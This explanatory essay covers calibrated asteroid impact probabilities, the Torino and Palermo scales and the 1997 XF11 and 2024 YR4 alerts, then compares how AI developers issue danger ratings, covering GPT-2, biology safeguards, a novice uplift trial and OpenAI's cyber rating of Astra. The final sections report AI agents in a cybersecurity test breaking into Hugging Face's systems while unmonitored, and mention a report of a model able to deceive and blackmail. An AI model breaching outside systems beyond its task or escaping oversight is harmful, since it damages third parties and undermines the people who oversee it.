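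If an impact probability is now p, the chance that it will ever reach a higher level c is at most p/c. From 1 per cent, the chance of ever reaching 20 per cent is therefore at most 1 in 20. Smaller rises can be much more likely. On 24 December 2004 the odds for 2004 MN4 were 1 in 60, and the chance that they would later reach 1 in 37 could have been as high as about 6 in 10. The chance is exactly p/c if the probability moves smoothly, as *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) shows with a more general formula. Asteroid probabilities jump with each batch of observations and can skip past c, so for them p/c is only an upper limit.

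Aldous tested the idea on betting prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, a race in which many commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had surged and then faded. When exactly one candidate will win and nobody starts as a strong favourite, theory predicts that on average three candidates will at some point reach a one-third chance of winning, five will reach 20 per cent, and eight will reach 12.5 per cent. The actual counts were three, five and ten, so the number of surges was about normal for a race with no clear leader at the start.

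*The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (Vereš, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2014) gives a rough idea of how these probabilities change, using a simulated year of observations by one telescope survey. The simulation included 133 asteroids that hit the Earth and 8,275 that passed within ten times the Moon's distance. About 30 per cent of the passing asteroids had an impact probability above one in a million at some point, but none exceeded 3 per cent. For those that hit, the probability usually climbed steadily, reaching 99 per cent an average of 29 days before impact for asteroids 300 metres across and 2 days before impact for those 10 metres across.

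The Earth's disc is about 1/360,000 of the area of a circle ten lunar distances in radius. Among 8,275 passes through that circle, one would expect about 0.02 impacts, or slightly more because of the Earth's gravity. Dividing that number by 0.03 gives an upper limit of about one asteroid expected ever to reach an impact probability of 3 per cent, which is consistent with the simulated result of none. This is a weak test, however, because the simulation started each orbit calculation from the asteroid's true orbit, which Vereš and colleagues acknowledge made the results more accurate than a real survey's would be.

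This reasoning assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, and with very few observations they may not be. The calculation then relies heavily on a *prior*, an assumption about which orbits were likely before anyone saw the asteroid. In *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015) reanalysed the first four observations of 2008 TC3, a small asteroid discovered about 20 hours before it hit the Earth. With two reasonable priors the impact probability was a few per cent, and with a third it was about 60 per cent. The prior matters less when the observations cover a longer period.

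Shared measurement errors are another threat to calibration. Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues (2024) describe how ESA's program allows for them in *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System*. When one observatory reports more than four positions within eight hours, the program multiplies their assumed errors by √(N/4), where N is the number of positions. Sixteen positions then carry the same weight as four independent ones. The rule would have done little to correct for the biased images from March 2004, because with only five or six positions it increases the assumed errors by at most 22 per cent.

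### D'Abramo's second probability

D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, argued that the published impact probability is the wrong figure for judging the danger from a newly discovered asteroid. He proposed using W, the fraction of listings that end in an impact. For asteroids of a given size, W is the number that hit the Earth each year divided by the number that monitoring programs newly list each year as possible impactors.

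For large asteroids this fraction is tiny. Under the formula D'Abramo used, asteroids at least D metres across hit the Earth 20 × D^−2.4 times a year, so those between 300 and 390 metres across hit about once every 94,000 years. If programs list about ten new asteroids of that size each year, roughly one listing in a million ends in an impact. D'Abramo put W for Apophis below one in a million, at least 26,000 times lower than the 1 in 38 that the Pisa system had calculated in 2004. He suggested that W would have shown from the beginning how the alert was likely to end.

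D'Abramo's main argument was that the published probability fluctuates. In an earlier version of his proposal, *A posteriori reading of Virtual Impactors impact probability*, he asked whether people should believe the first, second or third published value. He concluded that none of them is the chance that the figure will eventually reach 1. The 2010 paper calls W the "proper impact probability".

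The fluctuation does not support that conclusion. A calibrated probability has to change as observations arrive, and each value is correct given the observations available at the time. A calibrated probability of 1 in 38 has a 1 in 38 chance of eventually rising to 1. If the chance had been below one in a million, the published figure would have been badly wrong, and D'Abramo identifies no error in the orbit calculation that could explain such a difference.

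W is a different measure, meant for someone who knows only that an asteroid of a certain size is on the list. *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020), a study of archived images, counted 1,004 objects on JPL's list in April 2020. Astronomers had tracked 97 per cent of them for less than 47 days. An average over such a list can be very low even if a few of the objects are dangerous. W also leaves out everything astronomers learn about a particular asteroid after listing it, so if the published probability for a 300-metre asteroid rose to 99 per cent, its W would still be below one in a million.

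The orbit calculation also doesn't need W to correct for the rarity of impacts. Impacts are rare because very few possible orbits lead to the Earth. The calculation already measures what share of the remaining orbits do, so multiplying by a background rate would count that rarity twice. If astronomers know that some kinds of orbit are more common than others, they can include this in the prior, as Farnocchia and colleagues did in one of their calculations for 2008 TC3.

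D'Abramo also cited 2008 TC3 as a success for W, because W is close to 1 for asteroids of its size (2 to 4 metres). But his formula implies about three impacts a year in that range, or 18 over the six years of listings he used, and astronomers predicted only one. W is high for small asteroids because the calculation counts impacts by objects that nobody had listed. D'Abramo acknowledged that missed asteroids make W too high, but he did not apply this to 2008 TC3.

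Background impact rates can still help test whether the 2004 figure was plausible. D'Abramo's formula implies that asteroids of 300 metres or more hit Earth about once in 44,000 years, or a 0.23 per cent chance per century. Under the p/c limit, the chance that any asteroid of that size would ever reach a calibrated 2.7 per cent impact probability for a date in a given century is then at most about 1 in 12. Either the 2004 alert was a fairly unlikely event or the published probability was too high.

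Later findings about the flyby favour the first explanation. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) estimates, in one version of its calculation, that an encounter like the one in 2029 happens about once in 3,900 years. Together with a rate of one impact in 44,000 years, that suggests roughly eleven such close passes for every impact. An asteroid that was going to pass this close could easily have had a 2.7 per cent chance of impact while its path was still uncertain. A single case cannot show that the published probabilities are calibrated, but this one gives no reason to replace 1 in 37 with one in a million.

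W would be more useful as a description of the whole risk list. Readers who see hundreds of possible impactors could reasonably want to know that almost all of them will turn out to be harmless. But if W appeared beside the entry for a single asteroid, it would contradict the impact probability that astronomers had calculated from that asteroid's orbit.

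## How asteroid ratings are checked, worded and announced

Astronomers developed many of their rules for announcing a possible impact after a false alarm in March 1998. The asteroid, 1997 XF11, was about a mile wide, and Jim Scotti had discovered it from Kitt Peak three months earlier. Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, added new positions to the record and calculated that the asteroid would pass 46,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth in October 2028. On 11 March he published this in a circular asking astronomers for more observations. He also wrote a note for the press describing a collision as unlikely but "not entirely out of the question".

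### An announcement that nobody had checked

Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* explains that the circular was standard procedure, but the press note virtually ensured headlines around the world. The fullest account comes from Clark Chapman, an asteroid researcher who took part in the arguments that followed and severely criticized Marsden. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, reports that Marsden asked no outside scientist to check the result. Other astronomers could not repeat the calculation because Marsden usually kept new positions private for a month.

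Marsden gave no probability, but within two hours Alan Harris of JPL had worked one out from the distances in the circular. He compared the area of the Earth's disc with the area of a circle as wide as the stated uncertainty, and got about 0.1 per cent. That evening, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at JPL found that the region of uncertainty was in fact a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and that it missed the Earth. They waited about two hours for Marsden to send the new positions, then took 15 minutes to calculate a probability of less than 1 in 10^300, too small for their computer to represent. Yeomans emailed colleagues that the chance of impact was zero.

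According to Chapman, two colleagues asked Marsden that night to circulate JPL's result, and he refused. *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, from the National Association of Science Writers, gives a milder account, in which Marsden spent the next day giving television interviews and heard of JPL's calculation late, from reporters. On 12 March Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence of JPL found the asteroid in images from 1990. Using the longer record of observations, both groups calculated a miss of about 960,000 kilometres, and Marsden issued a new circular.

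The announcement needed a retraction because anyone who had handled the March evidence correctly would have found no danger in 2028. JPL's *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028*, the press release of 12 March, stated that Yeomans and Chodas had put the probability of an impact at zero before anyone found the old images. Karri Muinonen of the University of Helsinki later showed that the observations made by 22 December 1997 were enough to put it below 1 in 10^42. Many journalists wrongly concluded that the old images had ended the danger, as if new evidence had superseded a sound rating.

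Marsden (1999) defended himself on three grounds in *1997 XF11*. Helin's group had found the images quickly because his centre had posted the asteroid's predicted positions for 1990. He had also discovered paths by which it could have hit the Earth in 2037 or 2040, with a chance of up to 1 in 100,000. And astronomers had ignored the asteroid for months.

His last point is fair. The evidence that ruled out a 2028 impact had been on his website for more than two months, and nobody with suitable software had used it, partly for lack of funding. The other two points are weaker. He could have asked for old images without mentioning a collision. Chodas agreed with the figure of 1 in 100,000, but Marsden found those later paths only after the announcement, so they cannot have justified it.

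Chapman also criticised JPL's "zero". Yeomans and Chodas's plotting program had a fault that drew the strip at right angles to its true direction. The fault did not affect the probability, but the chance that two people working in a hurry had made some other mistake was far greater than 1 in 10^300. Chapman argued that astronomers should include the chance of their own errors in the uncertainty they report, and should not insist on any odds smaller than about one in a billion. The astronomers who ended the 2004 alert had not followed this advice, and their margin of error was too small.

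### Review and the suspicion of secrecy

After the alarm, NASA proposed that astronomers tell its officials about a predicted impact 24 hours before telling the public. Some commentators called this secrecy. The International Astronomical Union instead worked on a voluntary procedure in which other specialists would check a sensational prediction before its release. Marsden began releasing positions sooner, which made such checks possible.

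Andrea Milani of Pisa tried the procedure in March 1999. He had calculated that 1999 AN10, a mile-wide asteroid, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He sent his paper to colleagues, gave them two weeks to object, and then posted it on his website without publicity. In mid-April Benny Peiser, who ran an internet newsletter about impacts, came across the paper and alleged a cover-up. Milani had checked his result, but because he had done so quietly, he seemed to be hiding it. Newspapers around the world then reported the risk, though it was far too small to matter.

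In June Milani took a covered slide to a workshop in Turin. He told his colleagues that it described another possible impact and asked them to write rules for handling it, which he promised to follow. On the last day he applied their rules and uncovered the slide. The asteroid, 1998 OX4, was a couple of hundred metres across and had less than a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth, so he could announce it without a review. The rules allowed delay only for predictions that could cause alarm. Milani's group faced such a prediction in December 2004, when it withheld its ratings of 2004 MN4 for three days.

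### One scale for the public and another for specialists

The same workshop endorsed the Torino scale, which makes impact probabilities easier to understand. Richard Binzel of MIT had first designed a five-point scale, on which he rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5. He had accepted the mistaken probability of 0.1 per cent, and the scale could not correct that error.

CNEOS publishes the current descriptions of the levels, which the table condenses.

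| Torino level | What astronomers have calculated | Who should pay attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage | Nobody |
| 1 | A collision is extremely unlikely | Not the public |
| 2 | A collision is very unlikely, but the pass is somewhat close | Astronomers |
| 3 | At least a 1 per cent chance of local destruction | Astronomers, and the public and officials if the date is less than ten years away |
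| 4 | At least a 1 per cent chance of regional devastation | The same as for level 3 |
| 5 to 7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global damage | Astronomers urgently, and governments if the date is close enough |
| 8 to 10 | A certain collision | Everyone |

Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the damage an impact would do. An asteroid whose chance of impact passes 1 per cent can therefore go straight from level 2 to level 4, as 2004 MN4 did. Two or three asteroids reach level 1 each year, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. Only 2004 MN4 and 2024 YR4 have reached level 3 or above.

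Specialists need finer distinctions. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, objected that two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a Torino boundary, while two very different ones can share a level. They also wanted a rating that reflected the time left, which the Torino number omits. They accepted that its simplicity suited the public and proposed the Palermo scale for use among astronomers:

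PS = log10(p/(f·T)), where f = 0.03·E^(−4/5) a year

Here *p* is the impact probability, *T* is the number of years until the possible impact and *E* is the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT. The background rate *f* is the average number of impacts a year with at least that energy.

For 2004 MN4 at its peak, *p* was 0.027, *T* was about 24 years and *E* was about 1,500 megatons. The formula gives a background rate of about 0.000086 a year, or one such impact every 11,600 years. Over 24 years, the background risk is about 0.0021, so the predicted impact was about 13 times as likely as a random one of that size or larger. The logarithm of 13 is about 1.1, and Asteroid Day gives the recorded value as 1.10.

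The rating depends heavily on the background rate. 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across and would have hit the Earth at 17 kilometres a second. At the average density that Chesley and colleagues assume, it would have released roughly 10 megatons. The formula, which was fitted to estimates from 1994, implies that impacts of at least that energy happen about once in 210 years. Even at its peak impact probability of 3.1 per cent, the asteroid would therefore have rated about −0.1, slightly below the background risk. But Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides for IAWN, gives the average interval between impacts of this size as about 5,000 years. With that rate, the background risk is more than twenty times lower, and the same asteroid would have rated +1.3.

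Using two scales has also confused the public. In July 2002 journalists found a positive Palermo value for the asteroid 2002 NT7 on a technical website and correctly reported it as the first ever, but the scale was only about a year old. The asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1 on the Torino scale. In *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, Mulligan and Chapman urged astronomers to use only the Torino scale in public and keep their technical arguments to themselves, as seismologists had done when they replaced the Richter scale with other measures of magnitude. They noted that adding 2.5 to a Palermo value and rounding gives roughly the Torino level. For 2004 MN4 at its peak, this gives 4, the correct level.

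### New words for the same numbers

Mulligan and Chapman also complained that the public could not tell who the Torino descriptions were meant for. The original text for level 1 called for careful monitoring, which is work for astronomers. The original scale also described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and critics told Binzel that the scale was frightening people.

Binzel and his colleagues changed the phrase to "meriting attention by astronomers" and added that further observations would probably return the asteroid to level 0. They did not change the calculations. They published the new wording in a book chapter in autumn 2004, after almost a year of consultation and before the Apophis alert began. The changes can look like a response to the alert because MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* publicised them in April 2005.

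The added prediction is accurate, since a miss is likely even when the chance of impact is 1 in 37. But the wording hardly varies with the odds. CNEOS describes a return to 0 as "very likely" at levels 1 and 2 and "most likely" at levels 3 and 4, so readers could miss the difference between a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 37. The sentence also leaves out that the odds may rise before they fall.

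Peiser was not satisfied with the revision. He told Space.com, for Britt's *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* (2005), that both scales drew attention to asteroids before astronomers had reliable orbits for them, and that the reliability of the observations mattered more than the probability or size. Yeomans, quoted in MIT News, was more favourable. He expected the new wording to help assure the public that further observations would almost certainly rule out any impact astronomers could not exclude at first.

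Part of Peiser's objection fails because the impact probability already allows for sparse data. He is right about errors that the calculation leaves out, such as the shared bias in the March 2004 images. Marsden had proposed a measure closer to what Peiser wanted, the Purgatorio Ratio. It divides the length of the observed record by the time left until the possible impact, so a short record and a distant date give a low ratio. For 2004 MN4 on 27 December the ratio was about 0.022. Adding the March images would have raised it to 0.032, just as the danger disappeared. The ratio could be a useful note on data quality, but it cannot replace a hazard rating.

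### 2024 YR4 crosses 1 per cent

The ATLAS telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth. CNEOS, ESA's centre in Frascati and the Italian service NEODyS each calculated its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their first estimates were all about 0.05 per cent and within 20 per cent of each other. The slightly higher figures from ESA and NEODyS put the asteroid at level 1 on the Torino scale, while the CNEOS figure put it at 0. CNEOS raised its rating to 1 within about two days, after more observations.

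The centres posted the rating on their websites, but some of the people who could have used it did not see it. Lance Benner, who leads JPL's asteroid radar work, told Borzych that the Goldstone radar in California would probably have detected the asteroid if someone had sent its operators a text message by 28 December. That detection might have reduced the estimated risk to a negligible level before the rating reached level 1. By the time CNEOS had confirmed level 1, the asteroid was moving out of Goldstone's range. The larger radar at Arecibo could have reached it for a few more days, but it had collapsed in 2020. *2024 YR4* (2026) records that in April 2025 NASA and IAWN tried out an automatic alert on 2025 FA22, an asteroid that briefly reached level 1 with a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact.

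The odds kept rising during January. Around the middle of the month Farnocchia, who did most of the CNEOS calculations, simulated future observations and told NASA there was a 70 per cent chance that the impact probability would pass 1 per cent. Under the p/c limit, that forecast implied a current probability of at least 0.7 per cent. CNEOS's figure was still 0.55 per cent on 21 January, so either the forecast was too high or the published figure was too low. Around that date ESA had 0.99 per cent and NEODyS 0.89 per cent, both consistent with the forecast.

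Differences that large mattered because all three centres' estimates of the chance of an impact were close to 1 per cent, above which IAWN has to issue a warning for any asteroid more than about 10 metres across. NASA and ESA officials met on 21 January, and specialists from the three centres met on the next two days. They compared how much weight each gave to particular observations, which ones each had rejected and how each allowed for timing errors. Some observatories had sent positions without error estimates, and others had used outdated star catalogues. According to Farnocchia's slides, the specialists agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three centres should cross 1 per cent at the same time. All three did so on 27 January, and the asteroid went from Torino 1 to Torino 3.

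On the evening of 28 January, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, notified the agency's leaders and other parts of the US government by email. The email included the sentence "This is not an exercise." The next day she sent IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) to the United Nations and to a planning group of space agencies. This was the first such notice sent outside a drill. The United Nations passed it to member states on 30 January.

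The notice gave the impact probability as 1.3 per cent and the chance of a safe pass as almost 99 per cent. IAWN also explained that astronomers could observe the asteroid until early April 2025 and then not again until June 2028. By April the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1 per cent. Readers would therefore have known in advance that a rise would not mean the first figure was wrong. In two places, the notice mistakenly called the asteroid 2025 YR4.

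The asteroid also met the planning group's criteria for starting work on a space mission, which were an impact probability above 1 per cent, a size above 50 metres and an impact date within 50 years. On 5 February the group decided to wait until about the end of April, when it would have all the observations anyone could make that season and would have lost little time.

### How high the odds could have gone

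Farnocchia's slide of 4 February showed IAWN's steering committee how the probability might change in the meantime, with ten simulated histories and one for the best-estimate orbit. He expected the probability to fall below 0.1 per cent, but labelled the worst case ">20%".

That was the worst case for the observing season. If the asteroid had been on course for the Earth, the probability would eventually have reached 100 per cent, but not by April. The formula for the rise and fall of an impact probability gives a similar maximum. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres for the asteroid's predicted position in 2032, as calculated after the last observations of 2025. The Earth's effective width for this asteroid was about 16,700 kilometres. If the best estimate had put the asteroid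 exactly on the Earth, the probability would have been 16,700/(23,000 × 2.51), or about 29 per cent.

An asteroid that was going to hit could therefore have faded from view while its published chance of impact was roughly one in four. Governments would then have had to decide whether to prepare a mission at those odds or wait for the next observations. This was unlikely from the start, because when the chance of impact was 1.3 per cent, the probability that it would ever reach 20 per cent was at most about 1 in 15.

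The probability peaked on 18 February, after moonlight had prevented observations for a week. CNEOS, which had added just two new positions, put it at 3.1 per cent, ESA at 2.8 per cent and NEODyS at 2.3 per cent. More positions arrived that evening, and by 21 February the probability was below 1 per cent. IAWN's rules require a second notice when that happens, but the network first waited for further observations to confirm the fall. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), published on 24 February, gave the probability as 0.004 per cent and also stated the peak of 3.1 per cent.

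After astronomers ruled out a collision with the Earth, a collision with the Moon was still possible. Its probability rose to 3.8 per cent in the spring and to 4.3 per cent after the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) measured the asteroid's position in May 2025. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, and the Torino scale covers only the Earth. The figure stayed at 4.3 per cent for nine months because the asteroid was too faint to observe. JWST found it again in February 2026, half a standard deviation from its predicted position, so the published uncertainty had been reliable. The new orbit passes 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. NASA and ESA ruled out the collision on 5 March, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

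### NASA's review of the messaging

Fast and her predecessor, Lindley Johnson, ordered the NASA review in March 2025. Borzych, an air force colonel on a fellowship in their office, interviewed 36 specialists and read about 900 emails. He judged the messaging "generally a public relations success". Most of the news reports were accurate, and the effort to give the public a single account had delayed information by a few days at most.

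The officials who ran the response commissioned this verdict, and it is based on what journalists wrote, with no survey of what the public understood. Even so, Borzych recorded several problems. NASA staff needed approval from superiors to post a summary of facts already on public websites. ESA published sooner, and a few outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was doing little. CNEOS suggested approving a standard set of facts in advance, including the current probability, the Torino level and the dates when astronomers could next observe the asteroid. Some people in the field also complained that organisations had received too little credit for their early work because of the need to "control the narrative".

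NASA was most cautious about maps. On 29 January Johnson asked outside organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. At odds of around 1 per cent, such a map shows a line of threatened countries but leaves out the much longer stretch of space in which the asteroid would miss. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it so that the line crossed several more countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map might have prevented this by giving journalists something to check against, or it might have spread the alarm further. IAWN's notice had already listed the regions in words, so NASA was not keeping the location secret.

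### Crossing a threshold together

Without the agreement of 23 January, one agency might have announced Torino 3 while another still had the same asteroid at Torino 1, leaving the public to guess which was right. The comparison also gave the specialists a chance to find mistakes before they notified the United Nations. Specialists at a similar meeting would probably have caught Marsden's 1998 error. ESA, which already put the chance of impact at 0.99 per cent, waited about six days, with almost eight years left before the possible impact.

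But three centres provide a useful check only if they can reach different answers. They share the same observations, so a biased set of positions could mislead all of them. They can test each other's software and each other's judgement about which observations to trust. Once they have discussed those judgements and moved closer together, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. JWST's observers handled this better in 2026, when three teams measured the same images by different methods. The published comparison includes all three sets of results. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice by telescope observers earlier, during the alert. IAWN helped them avoid duplicating work but kept some overlap, so that no result depended on a single observatory.

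The centres' agreement appears to have been good coordination, since they kept much of their independence. Borzych reports that they checked one another's data without changing their own methods, and their figures for 18 February still differed by about a third. New observations from a large telescope in Chile on 21 January also gave them reason to move towards 1 per cent.

The promise to cross the 1 per cent threshold together could do harm in another case. If one centre has a sound estimate of 1.3 per cent and another has a sound estimate of 0.8 per cent for weeks, either the first must hold back a warning or the second must raise its figure without a scientific reason. Specialists deciding how much weight to give a doubtful observation would also know which choice would bring the centres into agreement. The centres could instead fix a rule in advance, such as issuing the notice when two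 of the three pass 1 per cent and printing all three figures in it. The public would then get one announcement without the centres having to agree.

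## How AI developers have issued and revised danger ratings

Astronomers have to issue a warning when an asteroid's chance of impact passes 1 per cent, but AI developers have no equivalent shared rule. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides how to describe the results. The best-known early warning came before any company had set thresholds.

### GPT-2 in 2019

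On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text a user gave it. The full model had learned from about 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it withheld the full model and published only a version about a twelfth of the size.

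OpenAI had tested how well GPT-2 predicted text, and the model set records on seven of eight standard datasets. But the company inferred the danger from the quality of the model's writing, without measuring whether it helped anyone deceive people. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, outside researchers had supplied some of the missing evidence. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

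The revision therefore rested mainly on new but thin evidence. Nine months without visible misuse of the smaller versions was only a rough guide to what people would do with the largest one. Two recent graduates had also trained a model of the same size and put it online in August. This made withholding GPT-2 less useful, which was a good reason to change the release decision but didn't affect how dangerous the model was. Nobody had measured the danger, so it is more accurate to say that OpenAI dropped a precaution than that it raised a false alarm, which is how people often remember GPT-2.

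### Two precautionary ratings in biology

By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had written thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring its staff to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than relying on tests fixed in advance. If they could not show this, the model needed stronger safeguards.

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first of Anthropic's models for which the company could not clearly rule out having passed its threshold for biological weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but because it could not clearly rule this out, it applied the safeguards it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included classifiers,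 separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and tighter security against theft of the model.

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic was classifying the model as "Level 3", meaning it posed "significantly higher risk". Anthropic had said only that it lacked proof the model was safe, but the article made this sound like a finding about the model. The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) could describe either a model or a set of safeguards until October 2024, and only the safeguards after that.

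Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards than to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but because of the timing, critics could accuse Anthropic of weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

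OpenAI reached a similar position two months later. In June 2025 it had warned that its models were approaching the "High" threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a virtual computer for its user. OpenAI had tested it with questions on planning biological work, fixing failed virology experiments and the practical knowledge that laboratory workers seldom write down. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High as a precaution.

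AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of an international review by experts, records that several developers released models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both ratings depended on what a novice could do with a model's help, which the laboratory trial of 153 people tested directly. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Active Site randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. Both groups attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

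Five people in the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with four in the group with models. The models therefore gave no visible help with the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important. But the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

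So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completion. If the models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would have had, by a rough calculation, less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 640 participants.

The trial is still the best direct evidence, and it counts against the more alarming interpretations of the written tests. A large effect, such as a fivefold rise in completion, would almost certainly have shown up. But a precautionary rating requires only that the developer cannot rule out a meaningful effect, and the trial did not rule one out, since its plausible range extends to 2.62. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in the trial.

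Neither company's later documents suggest that the trial led it to lower a rating. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still commits it to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its 2025 biology precautions approvingly as a precedent for its next steps in cybersecurity.

### The warning about Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity warnings began in December 2025, when it announced that its upcoming models would probably reach the "High" risk level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company cited an exercise in which models try to break into practice systems. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August, and a later model scored 76 per cent in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The forecast was correct, but the rapid rise in scores had made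 it easy to predict this result.

In an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At the time, OpenAI had not rated any model "Critical", the top level of its framework.

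Astra, a newer model still in development, had no part in the break-in. But after a few days of internal tests on Astra, and assessments by experts, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It said so publicly the next day. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many well-defended critical systems in actual use. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)
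- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary and promised further tests. Unlike IAWN in its notice about 2024 YR4, it did not indicate which way the rating was likely to move or when to expect an answer. Readers could not tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a small chance or a near certainty.

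OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test what the model could do.

### How much the rating slowed development

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Constantin also misreported a precedent in biology. OpenAI had taken precautions in June 2025, as its models approached High, the second-highest level. Constantin dated the precautions only to "June", which readers in August 2026 would take to mean June 2026, and wrote that the models had been nearing the top level.

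The Astra rating explains only part of the slowdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks. The pause included some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and so was much other work involving Astra.

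The rating itself led OpenAI to extend monitoring, from 7 August, to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or tested its strongest models with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, so the delays to that run lasted weeks. Its account does not separate the delays caused by the rating from those caused by the accident.

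OpenAI also announced on 18 August, before it had finished rating Astra, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical. If the new version changes the Critical threshold, readers will have trouble comparing later models with the first one to reach it.

### What the further tests found

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's new test of 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control of the program far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

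The expert-led tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. Astra attacked a well-defended browser and operating system without starting from a list of known flaws. In the browser, it combined several flaws so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer itself, outside the sandbox that confines web pages. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

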